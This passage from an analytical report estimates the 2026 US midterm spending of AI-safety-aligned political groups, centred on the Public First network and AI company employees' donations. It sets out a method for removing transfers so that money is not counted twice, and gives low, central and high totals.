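| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Eight smaller donors | Various | $41,650 |
| **Total** | | **$4,321,550** |

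Anthropic's employees, including its chief executive, Amodei, gave $3.36 million of this, or 78%. Amodei's gift arrived in May, and the super PAC could spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The company's condition applies to its own gifts, not to those its employees make as private citizens, so some money connected with Anthropic can still be spent on elections.

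Guardrails Alliance's early funding is less clear. *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (The Next Web, 2026) puts it at $5 million in the headline, but the group reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June. Some of the money may have been promised but not yet received, already spent, or held by its 501(c)(4).

Seven OpenAI employees and one former employee gave to Guardrails Alliance, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of a WIRED report. The largest of these gifts was $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's possible harms to society. He said he feared this research would go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable. Without a full donor list, it isn't possible to calculate what share of Guardrails Alliance's $11.7 million is untraceable.

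### The untraced share of the Public First network

Calculating the untraced share requires leaving out $4.35 million that the Public First super PAC passed to the other two committees. The remaining money came from two sources.

- Public First Action gave $1 million to Public First, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.94 million to Defending Our Values PAC, for a total of $24.34 million.
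- Named donors gave $4.32 million.

The total is $28.66 million, and the 501(c)(4) group's share is 85%. Its $24.34 million matches the total that Koltai found separately.

The main uncertainty is a gap of about $1 million at Jobs and Democracy PAC, which reported raising $20.74 million, but its listed donors gave only $19.7 million. The difference could be a refund from a vendor, which would count as a receipt but not as a donation. The committee had reported spending about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr. and then cancelled those entries. If the extra money came from named donors instead, the untraced share would fall to 82%.

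The same percentage should roughly apply to the super PACs' spending, because they had only $1.8 million left at the end of September. Transformer's tracker puts their independent expenditures at $26.4 million by 1 December, including $15.03 million for Bores. That supports Bloomberg's figure of $15 million for his race rather than Citation Needed's earlier count of $13.2 million.

In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to the 501(c)(4) group. He gave no names or amounts, and the public can't check the claim.

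### Direct contributions from AI company employees

By the end of March 2026, filings listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations, worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor gave over $12,500, but the median was $6,500. Three Anthropic donors together gave more than $285,000, about a third of the Anthropic total.

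These direct contributions are tiny beside the super PACs' budgets, but candidates can use them more freely. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that a campaign can use direct contributions to pay its staff and control its own message. A super PAC's badly judged advertisement may hurt the candidate it was meant to help. A dollar given directly is therefore probably worth more to a campaign than a dollar of super PAC spending, but that does not make direct contributions more important overall, because super PACs can buy far more advertising.

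The totals depend on matching donors to companies by the employer named in each filing. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker groups different versions of a company's name under one label, follows donations through intermediaries to the final recipient, and replaces filings with their amended versions.

Donation totals by company can still be wrong. Filings for $17,500 of donations listed one donor, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, as an OpenAI employee. Gifts below the $200 reporting threshold can be missing. Donations from a researcher who writes "self-employed" won't count towards any company.

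Employer totals also depend on how the tracker labels employers. Transformer lists $274,451 from Google employees, and the gifts on that page add up to that amount. They don't include Woolverton's $250,000 to Public First, probably because the tracker treats Google DeepMind as a separate employer. Including that gift would nearly double the Google total.

Matching a donor to an employer doesn't show why the donor gave. For example, Google employees gave $56,000 to three rival Democrats in Michigan's Senate race, but the filings don't show whether AI influenced the gifts. Gifts to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel are better evidence of an interest in AI policy, since all three wrote state AI laws, but a New York donor might also have liked Bores's views on housing.

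Transformer's newer page, *Anthropic*, lists $5.29 million in donations from the company's employees. Most of that went to committees, including $3.15 million to Public First and $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC with ties to Bores's campaign. That leaves less than $0.9 million for candidates, about the same as in March. Employees kept giving after March, so the newer page probably covers fewer candidates, and its total shouldn't replace the earlier one.

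The figures for individual candidates are easier to compare. Anthropic employees' donations to Bores rose from $186,000 in March to $263,000, and their donations to Wiener rose from just over $110,000 to $202,199. Rutinel had received $191,863 by the newer count.

Anthropic also has a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC. It collects voluntary donations from employees and can give directly to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that each employee may give up to $5,000 a year. AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October and given candidates $198,250 by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. These contributions belong on Anthropic's separate line because companies commonly use such PACs to support politicians who favour their business.

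### The dispute over secrecy

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. In April, Transformer criticised it for asking AI companies to be open while hiding its own donors. Several AI groups had the same legal form, but Public First Action was the only one passing money to super PACs at the time. Leading the Future moved money in the opposite direction, from its super PAC, which named its donors, to its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI.

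Michael Cohen, then the network's largest named individual donor, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He had given $500,000 to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy.

Cohen is right that many political groups work this way, and the arrangement is legal, but neither point answers the charge of inconsistency. A better defence is that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, as Transformer itself acknowledged. Disclosure by AI companies helps outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure by donors helps voters see who is trying to influence them. An OpenAI employee might also reasonably hesitate to oppose the company president's super PAC in public, although several employees did so through Guardrails Alliance.

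The criticism has become stronger since April, when Transformer traced at least $5.5 million from the 501(c)(4) group to its super PACs. By the end of September, the amount was more than four times as large. Transformer is not an opponent of AI safety, and its main donor, Coefficient Giving, supports much of the field.

The comparison with Leading the Future has limits too. FEC records show that the super PAC received $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, and $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Voters can use those names to judge the super PAC's advertisements, but the names don't show who else may have given to Build American AI.

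### Safety spending, commercial rivalry or both?

Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", which it compares with the oil and drug industries. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, so regulation could greatly affect their owners' wealth. But Campaign Legal Center also describes its industry total of more than $180 million as an effort to elect candidates, and that description doesn't fit Anthropic's $40 million if Public First Action obeyed the condition on that money.

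Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* labels Jobs and Democracy PAC a supporter of "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates". It counts $15,398,985 of the committee's money as industry contributions, almost exactly the amount Public First Action gave. It appears to treat all of Public First Action's money as industry money, even though the original donors are unknown and Anthropic's condition should have excluded the company's gifts.

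Others see a contest within the industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) argues that both sides can claim to act on principle while having obvious commercial interests. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit, calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI". That description fits their leading donors, but it leaves out people who give to Public First because they fear the technology.

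In February, Anthropic denied that the policies it supports are for its own benefit. It argued that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has charged that Anthropic's preferred rules would hurt startups. Anthropic's position partly answers him, because small companies would be exempt at least until they tried to compete with it in building the most powerful models.

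Other Trump allies have organised against the safety movement's agenda. Taylor Budowich, the president's former deputy chief of staff, leads Innovation Council Action, which promotes the administration's approach to AI and said it planned to spend $100 million. It is a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether those donors have commercial motives.

Leading the Future's donors face the opposite accusation, that their support for regulation is insincere. In October 2026, Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders gave "lip service" to regulation while funding a super PAC against candidates who supported it. Brockman had written in 2025 that supporting AI didn't mean opposing regulation, and OpenAI said that he and his wife had donated in a personal capacity.

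Anthropic's policy list contains evidence for both motives. In July the company asked for laws that would let the government impose civil penalties and, in serious cases, slow or block the release of dangerous models. Those powers could cost Anthropic a lot of money. The company also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. These measures could improve security, and they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

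Motives are easier to judge for donors at Anthropic's rivals than for Anthropic's own employees. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, even though Brockman was funding the campaign against Bores. Woolverton and Markov gave to Public First while working for Google DeepMind and Meta. Commercial loyalty can't easily explain those gifts, so concern about AI is the more likely reason. Anthropic's employees may be just as sincerely concerned, but their gifts also serve their company's interests, and the filings don't show which motive explains them.

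## How can the total be estimated without counting the same dollar twice?

By 30 September 2026, the four organisations in the Public First network had made at least $56.6 million in payments, but only about $27 million of that is known to have left the network. Nearly all the rest was payments from one of the four to another. Money can also be counted twice, on a smaller scale, when a charity funds an advocacy group, or when a group and its lobbying firm both report the same fee.

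### The method

1. List every legal entity in the set. A charity and its sister 501(c)(4) group are two entries, and so are Public First Action and the super PAC called Public First.
2. Fix the period and use it for every entity.
3. Collect each entity's disbursements, meaning everything it paid out in that period.
4. Remove transfers, the payments from one entity on the list to another.
5. Apply the inclusion rule, which counts all of a core group's spending but only the AI part of a mixed group's.
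6. Attach a range to each figure, and make it wide where the figure is a guess.

Steps 3 and 4 give the formula:

total = sum of all disbursements − sum of transfers within the set

A second route to the same total starts from receipts. An organisation's cash rises by what it receives minus what it pays out, so its disbursements equal its receipts minus the rise in its cash. The same holds for the whole set once every organisation's figures are added together. Each transfer then appears once on each side, as a payment by the sender and as a receipt by the recipient. Subtracting the transfers from both sides gives the check:

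total = money received from outside the set − rise in cash held by the set

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives a small example. From April to June, the super PAC received $3,410,150, all from individuals. Its cash rose by $47,708, and it reported paying out the other $3,362,442. Of that, $3.3 million went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, another PAC in its network, so only $62,442 went to outside recipients. This included $45,000 for a compliance and accounting firm and $15,000 for a communications consultant.

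The check doesn't account for debts. If a committee broadcasts an advertisement in September and pays for it in October, its September cash figures omit the advertisement, and a compiler who wants to include it has to add the rise in unpaid bills. Public First had no debts at the end of June, and Defending Our Values PAC had none on 3 June.

### The Public First network's accounts

In the table, U is the amount Public First Action spent outside the network, an amount no FEC report shows in full. The figures cover the period from each organisation's launch to 30 September 2026. The super PACs' totals come from Transformer's pages on Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

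| Organisation | Disbursements | Sent to others in the network | Refunded by a vendor | Left the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $24.34 million + U | $24.34 million | | U |
| Public First | $4.43 million | $4.34 million | | $0.09 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.07 million | | $0.98 million | $19.09 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.77 million | | | $7.77 million |
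| **Total** | **$56.61 million + U** | **$28.68 million** | **$0.98 million** | **$26.95 million + U** |

Before U is added to both, the naive sum is more than twice the corrected one because it counts money again when one group gives it to another. For example, the Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million and spent $4.43 million, but it made no independent expenditures, and 98% of its spending was gifts to the other two super PACs.

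The check works for the three super PACs, whose receipts are public. Together they raised $34.06 million. Subtracting the $4.34 million they passed among themselves and the $0.98 million refund leaves $28.74 million from outside the three. They started with nothing and held $1.78 million at the end of September, so they must have spent $26.96 million. This differs from the table by $0.01 million because of rounding.

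Jobs and Democracy PAC's receipts were about $1 million more than its listed donors gave, and most of the difference was a refund from a vendor. The committee's treasurer told the FEC in a *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) that the vendor, Bryson Gillette, had fully refunded a payment for digital advertising. FEC data list $979,408 from the vendor among the committee's receipts. The advertising was probably the cancelled campaign against Jesse Jackson Jr. Because the refund wasn't a donation, the share of the network's super PAC money that can't be traced to named donors is about 85%, not 82%.

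The check can't detect a refund or transfer that a compiler forgets to remove, because either one raises spending and receipts by the same amount. The two totals would still have agreed if the $979,408 refund had been left in. The check can catch a missing report or a wrong closing balance, but finding a missed transfer requires comparing the sender's list of payments with the recipient's list of gifts. For Public First, those lists differ by only about $10,000.

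### Finding the transfers

Defending Our Values PAC had raised $5,377,484 by 3 June. Individuals gave $161,000 of that, and the remaining 97% came from within the network. Searching for the exact name "Public First Action" gives 96% instead, because it leaves out $50,000 that Citation Needed lists under "Public First Action, Inc" in December 2025.

That error grew much more serious during the year. By the end of September, $16.8 million of the group's $24.3 million in gifts to its super PACs appeared under versions of the name that include "Inc". Someone who removed only gifts under the plain name would have counted more than two-thirds of the money twice.

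The layout of the FEC form also makes double counting hard to spot. The form has a line for transfers from affiliated committees, but both Public First and Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) show zero there. They list the 501(c)(4) group's gifts under "Other Federal Receipts", a line that gives dividends and interest as examples. A compiler who subtracted only the amounts on the transfers line would therefore have left these gifts in the total.

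Trackers can miss transfers too. Transformer lists one transfer out of Public First, the $2 million it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June. The super PAC's report shows three more to the same committee in the preceding weeks, for $750,000, $150,000 and $400,000. Axios found two more from the first quarter, $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC and $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Removing only the listed transfer would still have counted $2.34 million twice.

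Citation Needed avoids this by leaving transfers between the three super PACs out of its fundraising total, but that total fails the check. Citation Needed lists the network as having raised $12.9 million, spent $23.3 million and kept no cash, which is impossible without large debts. Its receipts are out of date. They fall $15.8 million short of the $28.7 million calculated above, and two sets of later gifts from Public First Action account for almost exactly the difference: $12.75 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $3.02 million to Defending Our Values PAC.

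Refunds and gifts of services can make the total too low as well as too high. Jobs and Democracy PAC received donated production work for an advertisement supporting Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Its treasurer wrote that the FEC's software recorded the gift as both a contribution and an operating expense, and left it off the schedule of independent expenditures. Adding up that schedule would therefore miss the Brooks advertisement. It would still include the refunded advertisement, because cutting the original notice to zero did not change the later report.

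### What Public First Action spent elsewhere

Public statements give a rough upper limit on what the 501(c)(4) group spent in its early months. Based on figures Axios reported, it had raised about $60 million by 20 June, and Brad Carson said in mid-April that it had more than $50 million in cash. If both statements are right, it had spent about $10 million at most by mid-April. Its super PACs had received $5.5 million of that, which leaves no more than about $4.5 million for everything else.

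Spending clearly grew after that, but by how much is uncertain. There are three reasonable values for U.

- The low estimate is $3 million, the amount that UA.News says the network sent to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. That committee isn't on the list of four, so the payment counts as a final outlay.
- The central estimate is $18.5 million. It adds $11 million for the July campaign aimed at conservatives, midway between the $7 million advertising budget and the $15 million announced for the whole effort. It also adds $4.5 million for staff, polling, lobbying and earlier advertisements, which assumes that the group spent half the possible maximum before mid-April and continued at the same rate.
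- The high estimate is $36 million. NDTV Profit reports that Public First put its own midterm spending at more than $63 million, and the super PACs account for $27 million of that.

These estimates put the network's total at $30 million, $45.5 million or $63 million. The first two cover spending through the end of September, and the third covers spending through the election. The super PACs had only $1.8 million left to spend in October unless they raised more, so the difference in dates matters less than the uncertainty about the 501(c)(4) group.

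The central estimate could count some money twice. Public First Action gave Defending Our Values PAC about $3 million between June and September, and may have counted those gifts as part of its $15 million effort to win over conservatives. If so, the estimate is up to $3 million too high.

Public First's figure of $63 million may have a similar problem. Adding the $3 million for Wiener's supporters to the naive sum of $56.6 million gives $59.6 million, not far below the group's figure. There is no evidence that Public First added its transfers to its spending, and the closeness may be a coincidence. But the published story doesn't explain how the group calculated its figure, so nobody outside the group can rule out that it counted the transfers.

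The network's fundraising and remaining cash provide another way to judge the three values. Public First Action appears to have raised at least $100 million by the end of July, counting Anthropic's second gift, and the super PACs raised about $4.3 million from named donors. Subtracting the super PACs' remaining cash leaves about $102.5 million. The network's total spending must be that amount minus whatever the 501(c)(4) group still held.

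The central estimate therefore implies that Public First Action had about $57 million in the bank five weeks before the election. The low estimate implies $72.5 million, which is hard to believe for a group in the middle of a campaign. The high estimate implies $39.5 million, ignoring the difference in dates. Carson promised in June that politicians who back AI safeguards would not have to stand alone in this or any later year, so the group may well have saved money for later years. But $57 million is a lot to hold back, so the central estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

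### Lobbying, advertising and grants

Super PAC transfers are the largest overlap, but the same money can also appear in several kinds of record.

A group's budget already includes its lobbying. The 2024 expenses of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, include its lobbying firms' fees and its own lobbyists' pay, so adding either would count it twice. A lobbying figure is useful only when a group's budget is unknown, because it sets a minimum for the group's spending. Once Encode's tax return for 2026 is available, the group's share of the nearly $50,000 spent in Nebraska should be removed from the total.

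The same rule applies to advertising. ARI's advertisements about Representative Lori Trahan are part of its budget for the year it paid for them. The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign needs its own line for now, because no usable figure exists for the institute's American policy work. If such a figure becomes available and includes the campaign, the separate line must be removed.

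The total counts spending, and grants are money received, so they never enter it directly. Open Philanthropy listed a grant of $3 million over two years to ARI, which becomes political spending only when ARI pays its staff, lobbyists and landlord. Adding a database of grants to the political total to measure the whole AI safety field would count that $3 million twice. Excluding every grant to a group on the political list from the grant total avoids this.

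This overlap can be hard to spot when the grant and the spending are recorded in different years. A database might list the whole $3 million in the year of the award, while ARI spends it over two years or more. The grant and the spending would not match in any single year, but a total across all the years would count every dollar twice.

A grant from one listed group to another is a transfer, even when a charity gives it to its sister 501(c)(4) group. If the giver is a mixed group, the grant has to be subtracted from its spending before the AI share of the rest is estimated. For example, if an economic-justice group spends $1 million, including a $100,000 grant to Encode for an AI bill and $50,000 on its own AI work, only the $50,000 belongs on its line, because Encode's budget will include the $100,000.

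The recipient determines when an individual's donation is counted. Dario Amodei's $1 million to Public First counts when one of the super PACs spends it. A donation to a candidate's own campaign counts immediately, since campaigns are outside the set.

### Low, central and high estimates

A total for 1 January 2024 to the election on 3 November 2026 has to combine filings, groups' own statements and guesses. The low estimate uses only amounts from filings or from news reports of particular payments. The central estimate adds announced budgets, discounted where there is reason to doubt them, and modest guesses for groups with no tax return. The high estimate uses the largest credible statements and larger assumed budgets.

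| Part of the total | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | $30.0 million | $45.5 million | $63.0 million |
| Guardrails Alliance and other safety committees | $1.3 million | $7.0 million | $12.6 million |
| Year-round advocacy groups | $5.8 million | $31.5 million | $63.9 million |
| Protect What's Human | $1.2 million | $3.3 million | $8.0 million |
| Direct contributions | $0 | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |
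| **Total** | **$38.3 million** | **$88.0 million** | **$148.7 million** |

About $66 million of the central estimate falls in 2026.

The high figure for other committees comes from a CNBC count, as summarised by UA.News, in which groups on the safety side spent $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million in general elections by 20 October. Subtracting the $26.4 million of independent expenditures that Public First's super PACs had reported by 1 December leaves at least $12.6 million for other committees. The summary doesn't identify those committees, and it puts both sides' total at about $78.5 million although the amounts it gives add up to only $73 million. Because of these problems, the low figure includes only what Guardrails Alliance is known to have spent. The central figure is the midpoint between the low and high figures.

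The estimate for year-round groups involves the most guesswork. ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had documented expenses of $5 million for 2024. The central estimate assumes they spent at the same rate in 2025 and 2026, and that each group without a return cost $1 million a year, roughly what the Center for AI Policy's six employees would have cost.

- In 2024, $5 million plus five other groups makes $10 million.
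- In 2025, $5 million plus seven others, and $0.3 million of lobbying by the AI Policy Network and the American Security Fund, makes $12.3 million.
- In 2026, $5 million plus six others makes $11 million for a full year, or $9.2 million for ten months.

The $1 million figure is certainly wrong for individual groups, and is probably too low for the Future of Life Institute and too high for PauseAI's American branch. The high estimate replaces it with $2.5 million, the average of the two documented budgets, and assumes that ARI and the Action Fund spent as much in each later year as they raised in 2024. The low estimate includes only documented amounts: the $5 million, $0.8 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and the Nebraska payments.

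For direct contributions, the central figure covers only Anthropic employees' gifts to Alex Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who all wrote state AI laws. The high figure covers all the candidate donations by Anthropic and OpenAI employees that Transformer had found by March. The low figure is zero because filings don't show why anyone gave.

The true total is unlikely to be near either end of the range, since that would require every line to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square the distance from each line's central value to its low or high, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a narrower range of about $57 million to $126 million. It isn't a formal confidence interval, because the lows and highs are judgements, not measured probabilities.

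### Which assumption matters most?

| Change to the central estimate | New total |
|---|---|
| Leave out mixed groups | $25 million |
| Leave out Anthropic's gifts as far as possible | $72 million |
| Add all of Anthropic's federal lobbying | $96 million |
| Use the low figures where tax returns are missing | $47 million |
| Use the high figures where tax returns are missing | $138 million |

Leaving out the mixed groups lowers the total by almost $63 million, more than any other single change. The Public First network accounts for $45.5 million of that, and ARI, Encode and the election committees account for the rest. Treating the network as a core group would preserve most of the total, but counting only groups whose stated purpose is to address catastrophic risk would cut it by about 70%.

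Company money affects the total much less than Anthropic's $40 million in gifts suggests. If Anthropic were added to the set of organisations, its gifts would become transfers within the set, and the total would rise only by the company's own lobbying, about $8 million from 2024 to June 2026. Excluding Anthropic's money instead would not remove the full $40 million from the central estimate. If Public First Action respected the ban on election spending that Sledge describes, none of the gifts went to the super PACs or to Wiener's supporters, so at most $15.5 million of the central estimate can be Anthropic's.

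The missing tax returns create the widest range, about $91 million from lowest to highest. Public First Action's 2026 return should replace its range of $3 million to $36 million with an actual figure, though perhaps not until November 2027. If the advocacy groups use the calendar year, their 2025 returns were due by mid-November 2026 at the latest, so a compiler could soon start replacing the $1 million guesses with reported figures.
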